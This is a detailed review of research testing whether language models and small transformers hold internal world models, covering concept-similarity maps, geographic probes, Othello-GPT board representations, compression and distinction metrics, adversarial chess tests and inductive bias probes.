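Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, built a map directly from hidden states. They showed Llama 3 70B descriptions paired with words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the hidden state from which the model predicted the next word. With 24 example pairs, the model gave the intended word 89% of the time.

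Xu and colleagues then found that the similarities between objects after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with those after 120 examples. After 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97. They conclude that learning to predict text gives rise to a stable, human-like structure of concepts. The two teams tested different kinds of stability, so this conclusion does not necessarily contradict that of Suresh and colleagues.

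| Study | Main models | What changed between maps | Agreement between maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | GPT-3 | The task | 72% of variation shared between two tasks, less than half with the third |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro Vision | The random starting point of the fit | 37 of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions above 0.90 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | The examples before the question | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 |

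A model could be stable in the second and third ways and still give different maps in different tasks. Llama 3 is newer than GPT-3 and may be more consistent across tasks, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it on ratings or feature lists. The measures also differ, and a correlation of 0.80 looks stronger than the equivalent 64% of the variation.

Xu and colleagues note that models don't necessarily draw on this structure when they write ordinary text. Their map predicted 52.4% of human odd-one-out choices, well below the maximum of 67.7% set by disagreement between people, and did worst when people seemed to choose by colour or texture. Xu, Peng and colleagues report a similar weakness in models trained without images, across about 4,442 words, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*.

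When two maps disagree, researchers can focus on the questions for which the maps predict different answers. *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts* compares a map based on human feature lists with one that adds features from AI. For example, an accordion is closer to a flute than to a geyser in one map, but closer to the geyser in the other. The researchers found 1,424 such triplets and asked 31 people to judge them. A similar test could compare two maps of the same language model.

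### How much of the internal map the choices recover

The largest comparison of this kind is *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common nouns, in more than 17.5 million trials. In a forced-choice task, the model was given a noun and a list of 16 others, and picked the two most closely related to it. Comparing a noun with all the others took 313 lists. In a free-association task, the model named five words associated with the noun, and repeated this 126 times.

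The researchers counted how often each noun led to each response, and gave less weight to responses that were common overall. They treated two nouns as similar if they had similar patterns of responses. They then checked how well these similarities matched those between the model's hidden states for the same nouns. For comparison, they used FastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector based on how people use it in text, and BERT, an older language model. They also averaged the similarities in the hidden states of the seven other models.

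| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The forced choices therefore recovered part of the internal map, and clearly more of it than simple word statistics did. Schiekiera and colleagues think free association did worse because the answers can be any word in the vocabulary, so two similar nouns may share few responses. Forced choice compares every noun with the same set of alternatives.

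But the hidden states of other models predicted a model's hidden-state similarities much better than its own choices did. In a test on held-out words, FastText, BERT and the other models together explained 56.9% of the variance in those similarities. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7%. Most of the structure seems to be common to language models, so a map that matches a model's hidden states may still reveal little specific to that model.

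The recovered map is also coarse. On average, a noun's five nearest neighbours in the forced-choice map included only one of its five nearest neighbours in the hidden states. The match depends on which hidden states the researchers use. The forced-choice correlation was 0.46 when they took the states from the task's own instructions and 0.35 when they averaged them over ordinary sentences.

### Land or water

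With geography, anyone can compare the result with the real map. In August 2025, a blogger called henry published *How does a blind model see the earth*, which shows maps of the world made entirely from one-word answers. Each prompt gave a latitude and longitude and told the model to answer only "Land" if the location was over land or "Water" if it was over water. Most maps had one point every two degrees, which takes 16,200 questions per map.

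Where an interface returned log-probabilities, henry applied a softmax to those for "Land" and "Water" so that the two probabilities added up to one. If the model gave "Land" a probability of 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, the adjusted probability of land would be 0.75. This value set the brightness of one point on the map. For most models without log-probabilities, henry asked each question four times and used the share of "Land" answers, which allows only five levels of brightness. The resulting map can still be recognisable. Willison (2025), in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, lists the Gemini 2.5 Flash map among the better results.

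The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, with 500 million parameters, classified the whole planet as land. The 7-billion-parameter model produced separate blobs for the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania. Larger models in the series added Africa and South America, and then clearer coastlines. Some of the best maps came from the largest Llama 3.1 model and GPT-4.1.

henry argues from the errors of the smaller models that they don't just store individual places. If they did, we would expect spots of land around big cities, which training texts mention often, and guesswork elsewhere. The maps instead show large, smooth shapes, roughly where the continents are. This suggests that the models have some notion of which locations are near each other, and it is reasonable evidence against a table of separate places.

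The smooth blobs are weaker evidence for an internal map, because a model could also produce them by remembering a few coordinates and giving similar answers for similar numbers. One of the Qwen maps has a cross along the lines where latitude and longitude are equal, which nothing in the real geography would explain. This is a faint sign that the numbers themselves affect the answers.

Some readers objected that the training data must contain many coordinates, in Wikipedia articles and geographic databases. This makes the good maps less surprising and explains where the information came from, but not how the model stores it. A model could store the coordinates one by one or compress them into something more like a map.

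The wording of the prompt may also affect the results. henry reports that the exact phrasing made little difference, but gives no measurements. When a reader used the same method to draw the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical shape, GPT-4o produced a noticeably better picture with a slightly different prompt. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings agreed more closely with people's after the researchers revised the instructions to ask for a number and a brief reason.

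A stronger test would look for the same errors in a different task. One Qwen map greatly exaggerated the size of Australia. If that model also drew Australia too large when asked for a picture in code, or overestimated distances between Australian cities, its answers in both tasks would probably depend on the same information. Without such a test, the map could reflect knowledge that the model uses only for land-or-water questions.

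### Coordinates in the hidden states

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for a map in its hidden states. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2's hidden states for the place names. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, repeated this with Llama 3 8B and trained the probes to predict positions in three dimensions, as on a globe. For places that the probes hadn't seen in training, the average error was 535 miles, about the distance from Paris to Berlin. This figure leaves out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model had failed to say which country they were in, so the error for the full set would probably be larger.

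This experiment starts with a name and recovers a position, while the land-or-water question starts with a position and elicits a fact about it. A model could be good at one task and bad at the other. The probes were trained on thousands of true coordinates and may have found information that the model doesn't use. The land-or-water maps need no trained decoder and contain information that clearly affects the model's answers, but they can't show how the model stores it.

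As Li and colleagues pointed out, simple word statistics already contain a rough map. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how good this map is by running the same kind of probe on fixed word vectors. Some vectors were averages over the words in a place's name, while others each represented the whole Wikipedia article about a particular place. The table shows the share of the variance in latitude and longitude that the probes explained (R²), and their median error on places held out from training.

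| What the probe used | R² for latitude | R² for longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Hidden states of Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Hidden states of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

Llama's hidden states are clearly the most precise, but a high R² doesn't require knowing where places are within their countries. Predicting the average location of a place's country would give an R² of at least 0.96. Within countries, even Llama's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude). The same caution applies to *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), which recovered approximate locations from names that already included the country, such as "Manhattan, United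 States".

Barenholtz also trained probes on all but one continent and tested them on the one left out. Every representation, including Llama's, did worse than always guessing the average location of the places in that continent. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models have no internal map. The comparison doesn't show whether Llama's advantage comes from richer word associations or from something different in kind.

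Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics contain a map at all. Suppose that the probability of two place names occurring near each other in a text depends only on how often each name occurs and on the distance d between the places:

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(d)

Here C is a function that typically decreases with the distance between the places. The paper shows that word vectors learned from such statistics change gradually across the map along their main directions. A linear probe can combine these gradual changes to recover the coordinates. For the 48 contiguous US states, the predicted patterns resembled those in both word vectors and the hidden states of a language model.

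The same reasoning correctly predicts that the months of the year form a circle. The circle remained even when the researchers deleted all the statistics on how often months occur near each other, because other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". A map in a model's hidden states can therefore come from many weak associations between words, even if no text describes the map.

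## Testing for a hidden world state with sequences

Word associations can produce a rough map of the world because the locations of cities are fixed. In a board game, the world state changes with every move, so a network has to infer it from the previous moves. Games also have exact rules, so an observer can check whether each output is legal.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

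These figures don't show that the network represents a board. The experiment with a quarter of the game tree missing ruled out pure memorisation, but there are many possibilities between memorising games and tracking all 64 squares. The top prediction only has to be one of several legal moves, and a network might find one by combining shortcuts based on patterns such as which squares tend to become available late in the game.

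The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* compares the network to a crow that listens to people playing Othello indoors and begins to call out legal moves. The crow might just have picked up habits of play. Seeds on the windowsill laid out like the current position would be better evidence that it tracks the game, and the evidence would be stronger still if moving a seed changed the crow's next call.

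To look for a representation of the board inside the network, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from a hidden state whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for probes on an untrained network. Probes with a nonlinear layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe may compute the board itself instead of finding it in the network.

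Later work removed most of this doubt. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let m be 1 for discs belonging to the player about to move and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour is the product m · t, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. No linear formula can compute this product from m and t, which explains why the linear probes for colour did badly. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached over 99% accuracy from the fourth layer on, as Singh, Wen and colleagues recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

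Several studies support this result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear representation of the board even in a one-layer network, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models learned similar features of the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with simple predictors that used only the moves. The claim that Othello-GPT represents a board was best supported with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

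Li and colleagues also moved the seeds. They chose a disc, such as a white one on E6, and adjusted the hidden state x in small steps until the probe read the disc as black:

x′ = x − α · ∂(probe's error relative to the altered board)/∂x

Here α sets the size of each step. They repeated this in every later layer, because those layers also draw on unaltered information from earlier moves. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted the wrong and missing moves. Measured against the altered board, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned what follows such positions from examples, so this is good evidence that it uses the board representation to choose moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that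 a probe from ordinary Othello could also steer a network's moves in a variant with different rules.

The probes are unlikely to be reconstructing the board from the legal moves, which would mean that the interventions just swap one set of legal moves for another. Late in the game, with ten squares empty, at most 1,024 different sets of legal moves are possible, far too few to determine the colours of 54 discs. The probes could hardly average over 99% accuracy if they had to guess many of these colours.

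### A board computed by local rules

Finding a board in the hidden states doesn't show how the network computes it. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found evidence of many separate rules that each apply to a small part of the board. One neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The neuron doesn't respond to this pattern elsewhere on the board. Its rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the result.

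Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron. In layer 5, the trees explained most of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. When this pattern was present, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, it fell that far in only 0.8% of cases. The neurons clearly matter, but the network can usually identify the move without them.

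People who think the network represents the board can accept all of this. Singh and colleagues themselves describe a network that first updates a board and then reads the legal moves from it, and many of their rules belong to the second step. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the board as an accurate but imperfect internal model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model requires a simple way to read the correct state from the hidden states, but it allows the computation behind them to be untidy.

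A reader of Lin and colleagues' post also argued that local rules may be close to the best this kind of network can do. The late layers contain the fully computed board after the previous move, but the early layers that process the next move can't access it. The network therefore has to compute each board from scratch in a fixed number of steps.

A patchwork of rules may still have gaps that ordinary games rarely expose. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measures the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, instead of looking only at its top prediction. This total rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58.

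### When two histories reach the same state

An observer who can't see a network's hidden states can still compare what it predicts after different histories. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, two histories count as the same state exactly when every continuation is legal after both or after neither. If this rule sorts all histories into a finite number of groups, the smallest machine that always tells legal sequences from illegal ones has one state for each group. This is why longer sequences could separate positions on the five-position line that allowed the same next moves.

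"State" here covers only what affects which moves are legal. All finished games of Othello count as the same state, whoever won, because no further move is legal. A network could therefore pass any test based on the theorem without representing the winner.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a model that accepts exactly the legal next moves after every legal history also accepts exactly the legal sequences. Being almost right about next moves guarantees much less. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that always treats all seven columns as legal is right in more than 99% of states, although it keeps no record of the discs.

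### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues use the theorem to derive two measures. Both compare the continuations a model accepts after two histories. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every move a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01.

The compression test measures whether a model treats two histories alike when they reach the same state. In a small version of the game with two columns, L and R, that hold two discs each, the histories LR and RL both leave one disc in each column. A model might give L and R a probability of 0.5 each after LR, but 0.995 and 0.005 after RL. Its top predictions are all legal, but it accepts R after LR and rejects it after RL, so it fails on this pair. The compression score is the share of pairs that a model passes. For maps and Othello, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that the model accepted after one history and counted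 a single rejection after the other as a failure.

Distinction measures whether the model finds the continuations that separate different states. After LL the left column is full, while after LR it has room for one more disc. The shortest continuations that are legal after LR but not after LL are L and RL, which form the boundary between the two states. R alone doesn't separate them, because it is legal after both.

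Let B be the true boundary, and let D contain all continuations, short or long, that are legal after LR but not after LL. Bₘ and Dₘ are the corresponding sets according to the model. Then

recall = |B ∩ Dₘ| / |B| and precision = |Bₘ ∩ D| / |Bₘ|

Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's boundary that really separates the states. The table shows two models that each make one mistake.

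| Mistake | Model's boundary | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts L after LLR, although the left column is full | L | 1/2 | 1 |
| Predicts the end of the game after LL, and so rejects R | L, R | 1 | 1/2 |

### Manhattan, Othello and logic puzzles

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each consisting of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from the shortest paths between the start and end points of taxi rides, one from shortest paths with simulated traffic, and one from random walks. They also tested two of Li and colleagues' networks, Othello-GPT and one trained on championship games.

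The researchers then introduced detours by occasionally replacing the network's chosen move with a random legal one and letting the network continue from there. The last column shows the fraction of complete routes or games that were valid when each move had a 1% chance of being replaced. Without detours, the fraction was at least 0.96 for every network.

| Training data | Next move legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 1% detours |
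|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Othello, random games | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The first network found the true shortest path 97% of the time, but fewer than one in ten of its routes were valid when each move had a 10% chance of a detour. Anyone using it for ordinary directions would have thought it knew the city. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time when the researchers replaced three quarters of its moves. It separated different states almost perfectly but passed only half of the compression tests. Its compression score was 1.00 on tests with single next moves, so those tests alone would have missed this problem.

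Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions for 6,400 pairs of start and destination. They added real streets while a route was valid. When a route took an impossible turn, they added whichever false street made the most later steps possible. The resulting map has streets that supposedly run northwest but leave the intersection facing east, and others that would need flyovers. Nearly 2,000 of the routes couldn't be fitted in at all. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors aren't just random. But because this method turns any set of directions into a map, the picture illustrates the errors without showing that the network stores these false streets.

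The last test used seating puzzles and eight language models available in 2024. Three people sit in three seats, and the state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far allow. For example, "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3, A is in seat 1" lead to the same state. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one possible arrangement, but it scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53 on compression.

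These low scores partly reflect how strict the test is. The researchers asked about five further statements for each pair of histories, and the model failed on a pair if its verdicts differed for any of the five. A model that judges each statement correctly 84% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently, would give matching verdicts on a single statement 73% of the time but on all five only 21% of the time. GPT-4's score is what we would expect from a model that usually works out the state but sometimes makes mistakes.

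### Adversarial sequences

The compression and distinction scores depend on the threshold ε, which is an arbitrary choice. With ε at 0.1, the random-walk network scored 0.16 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall. With ε at one in a million, its compression score rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11 because it now accepted many illegal moves. None of the thresholds that Vafa and colleagues tried made any of the Manhattan networks score well on every measure.

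*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids this choice by looking only at the move a model picks. The paper calls a model sound if it picks a legal move after every legal history. One illegal pick shows that a model isn't sound, so there is no need to define which other moves the model accepts.

They tested this on chess. An adversary plays White and makes only legal moves, while the model plays Black and always picks its most likely move. On each turn, the strongest adversary considers every legal move a and looks up the model's probabilities for Black's replies. It then plays the move that makes some illegal reply b as likely as possible:

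chosen move = argmax over legal a of [max over illegal b of p(b | history, a)]

For example, if the most likely illegal reply has a probability of 0.02 after one White move and 0.3 after another, the adversary plays the second. If the model still replies with a legal move, the adversary searches again on its next turn.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of chess games and four training methods. Three sets contained random games (500,000, two million and ten million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, eight million games by the program Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Some models learned to predict the next move in the usual way, while others learned to spread their probability over all legal moves. The researchers trained both kinds with and without also teaching them to predict the board.

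On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest sets picked legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. But none of the 24 models was sound, and the strongest adversary almost always provoked an illegal pick from most of them. The table shows how often five opponents did so against two of the models trained in the usual way. Each opponent played 1,000 games, which began with ten moves from a training game, except in the last column, where they began with 60 random moves.

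| How White chooses its moves | Ten million random games | Lichess games | Lichess games, random opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most likely | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| At random | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Picks the legal move the model finds least likely | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Makes a board probe as wrong as possible | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Picks the legal move the model finds most likely | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

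A pick also counted as illegal if it predicted that the game had ended when it hadn't. Such predictions made up slightly more than half of the strongest adversary's successes against the model trained on random games. The Lichess model did much better from familiar openings, but its results from random openings showed that this depended on the games staying close to the kind it had learned from.

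The strongest adversary needs the model's probabilities. An observer who saw only the moves could still play at random, which would expose the first model quickly but might need many games to expose the second.

Soundness is also a weak requirement. Even the program that always answers "stay" on the five-position line would meet it. Adversarial sequences can find failures that other tests miss, but a model that passes them may still have no world state. Compression and distinction are more informative about whether it has one because they consider all the moves a model accepts.

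### What a failure shows

Suppose a chess model outputs a rook move that starts from an empty square. The model may have no record of the board, a record with an error, or a correct record that it did not use.

Small error rates on individual squares add up across a whole board. If a network tracked each of 64 squares with 99% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get the whole board right only 53% of the time. Inaccurate tracking may be part of the problem for the championship Othello network, since even nonlinear probes misclassify at least 9% of its squares.

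The chess model's errors, though, are too concentrated in particular positions to be random noise. The model trained on ten million random games picked an illegal move 0.14% of the time on test games. If these errors were equally likely in every position, about 7% of games would contain one within 50 of the model's moves, but the strongest adversary induced one in 97% of games. This would fit a patchwork of rules with gaps, or an internal board that becomes unreliable in certain situations.

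Evidence also suggests that models can make illegal moves even when their hidden states represent the board correctly. When the adversary that targeted the board probe caused the same model to make illegal moves, only 14% of those moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. The hidden states therefore usually contained enough information to rule out the move. Training models to also predict the board made the probes almost perfect on the larger sets of games but barely reduced the failure rate. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that, in most of their models, the board found by the probes plays no causal role in choosing moves.

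This doesn't necessarily contradict the Othello interventions, because the experiments differ. Balogh and Jelasity didn't alter the hidden states, and they probed only the last layer, where a network may have already finished using its representation of the board. They also found that the change to the hidden state that would most improve the probe's prediction is almost perpendicular to the change that would most improve the model's. But two random directions in 768 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular too, so this is weak evidence that the two predictions are unrelated.

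The type of illegal move is another clue. If a model moves a piece that isn't there, or one that belongs to its opponent, its board is probably wrong. If it moves a blocked piece or castles when it shouldn't, it might have the wrong board or be misapplying a rule. These ambiguous errors were among the most common for every model. Retraining a network on a new task that depends on the board can provide further evidence.

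### Whether the training data could reveal the rules

Good players almost never make certain legal but terrible moves. A network trained only on their games can't distinguish these moves from illegal ones, and its training loss barely increases if it treats them as impossible. Similarly, a perfect predictor of shortest paths would reject any legal turn that leads away from the destination. Its distinction recall would be low even if it had a complete map, so the shortest-path network's score of 0.20 is only weak evidence that it lacks such a map.

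Compression is a fairer test of this network. The shortest path from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the driver reached the intersection, so a perfect predictor would make the same predictions after either history. The score of 0.10 is therefore more likely to reflect a failure of the network, although some test histories may have included detours that never occur in shortest paths. With simulated traffic, however, earlier turns give some information about which streets are congested, so a good predictor should sometimes make different predictions after histories that end at the same intersection.

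Random games reveal more of the rules because they include bad moves as often as good ones. This may be why Othello-GPT did so much better than the championship network. But Othello-GPT also trained on 20 million games, compared with about 112,000 for the championship network, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the type of play. Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models on random and high-quality datasets of the same size. With 500,000 games in each, a random opponent got the model trained on random games to choose an illegal move 95% of the time, compared with 82% for the model trained on high-quality games.

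Even models shown all the legal moves in training were not sound. The strongest adversary succeeded in 99% of games against the one trained on ten million random games. Many models trained this way became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board, which would work at any length. However, GPT-2-style networks like these learn a separate vector for each position in a text, and the vectors for positions beyond the length of the training games are never trained. The late failures may therefore have little to do with how the models represent the board.

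Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method can always learn exactly which sequences are legal from legal examples alone, even for worlds with finitely many states. This is because a sequence missing from the examples might be illegal or might not have come up yet. But Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, under reasonable assumptions, a learner can eventually produce only legal sequences if it doesn't have to produce all of them.

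## Testing what a model learns from a few examples

Researchers can also teach a trained network something new from a few examples and see how it generalises, whereas the compression and distinction tests examine predictions the network already makes. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so the rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in some ways and not in others. A network that tracks the board in Othello should more easily learn rules that depend on the board.

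*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Keyon Vafa and three colleagues, turns this idea into a measurement called the inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it reads only the network's outputs, not its hidden states, but the observer must be able to train the network.

### How the inductive bias probe works

The researchers start with the states they want to test for, such as positions on a line or Othello boards. They assign each state an output of 0 or 1 by coin toss, so histories that lead to the same state always share an output. They then fine-tune (further train) the network on 100 histories and their outputs, and record its predictions for other histories. They do this 100 times, starting from the original network each time and using new coin tosses.

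If the examples don't include a state, either prediction for it is acceptable. The researchers therefore check which histories get the same prediction. Let φ(x) be the state after history x, and m_D(x) the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are probabilities over random datasets and random pairs of histories:

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = P( m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

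R-IB measures whether the network respects state, by making the same prediction for histories that end in the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states, by making different predictions for histories that end in different states.

Suppose a line has two positions and the walker starts at position 1. A network learns from two examples, "stay, stay, stay", which ends at position 1, and "right, stay", which ends at position 2. The observer then records the network's predictions for "stay" and "right, left", which end at position 1, and for "right" and "stay, right", which end at position 2. The table shows these four predictions, in that order, for three ways of generalising.

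| Outputs drawn for positions 1 and 2 | By position | By odd or even number of moves | First example's output for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| R-IB | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D-IB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

A network that uses position and one that uses the number of moves both fit the two examples perfectly, so only their predictions for other histories distinguish them. The last column shows why R-IB isn't enough on its own, since a network can get a perfect R-IB by giving every history the same output. D-IB isn't enough on its own either, because a network that chose each output by coin toss would have a D-IB of 0.5, as high as the network that uses position, though its R-IB would also be only 0.5.

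Even perfect generalisation gives a D-IB of 0.5 here, because two positions draw the same output half the time. The paper rescales its results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Some worlds have continuous states, such as the positions and speeds of planets, so the general version of the probe measures how far apart two predictions are. In its simplest form, the distance between two inputs is the average squared difference between their predictions:

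d(x, x′) = average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

The researchers compute the same distance for an oracle, a simple model that learns from the same datasets but receives the true state as its input. If the network generalises from the true state, it should treat two inputs alike whenever the oracle does. The network's distances, plotted against the oracle's, would then fall on a 45-degree line.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

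Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. To test whether a network could likewise go from predicting orbits to learning the law behind them, researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens.

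The transformer predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Repeating a planet's last position would already explain more than 99.8% of the variation around the average position in its orbit. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this method's for the next step, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

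In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of this state. The fine-tuned transformer often made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions often differed between similar states.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity between a planet and its star, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points for the eight planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. An oracle that looked up the two most similar known states did well with the same data.

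In a larger test, the transformer learned from about 10,000 solar systems. The researchers then took five random samples of its predictions and ran symbolic regression on each, searching for a short formula that reproduced them. Each sample led to a different law, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The oracle's predictions led to the correct law all five times.

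The researchers conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five laws came from one fine-tuned network. If its predictions followed no simple formula, a search that can combine sines, cosines and exponentials would probably fit each sample's errors differently. The results are good evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law, but not that it contained five different laws.

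The failure persisted in an easier setting with only two bodies of similar mass, where the transformer was given two of the true forces on each path. In this setting, the search found a force proportional to m₁/exp(r), which does get weaker with distance.

### Positions and boards

The researchers also tested networks trained on moves along a line of five positions and on games of Othello. As a baseline, they fine-tuned randomly initialized networks on the same small datasets. The table gives some of the scores, with the baseline first in each cell. RNNs, LSTMs and Mamba networks, unlike transformers, update a running summary as they read.

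| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |

On the line, training made every network more likely to treat histories with the same final position alike. Scores were high for lines with two positions but fell as positions were added, and the transformer did worst throughout.

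In Othello, training barely changed the transformer's R-IB and clearly lowered its D-IB. Without the untrained baseline, an R-IB of 0.703 might have looked like partial knowledge of the board. Two random games rarely reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by ignoring order. To guard against this shortcut, the researchers tested only histories from a set of 210 ten-move openings that all reorder the same moves.

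But training had taught the transformer something useful about the board. When it learned to predict whether there were more black or white discs, its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 75.4% for the untrained transformer. The trained transformer also did better at comparing the two halves of the board and at predicting which player had more discs along the edge.

The probe may have missed this because it assigns random outputs to different boards regardless of how similar they are. A network that tracks each square separately would probably make similar predictions for two boards that differ by one disc, which would lower its D-IB. Unlike the random outputs, the balance of black and white discs changes little between similar boards.

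The results in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* don't support its claim that networks with better probe scores also do better on these new tasks. The paper reports correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy on the three tasks and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), but omits their signs. All three are negative when recalculated from the published scores, so networks with better ratios tended to be less accurate. The correlations remain negative without the untrained RNN, which is an extreme outlier.

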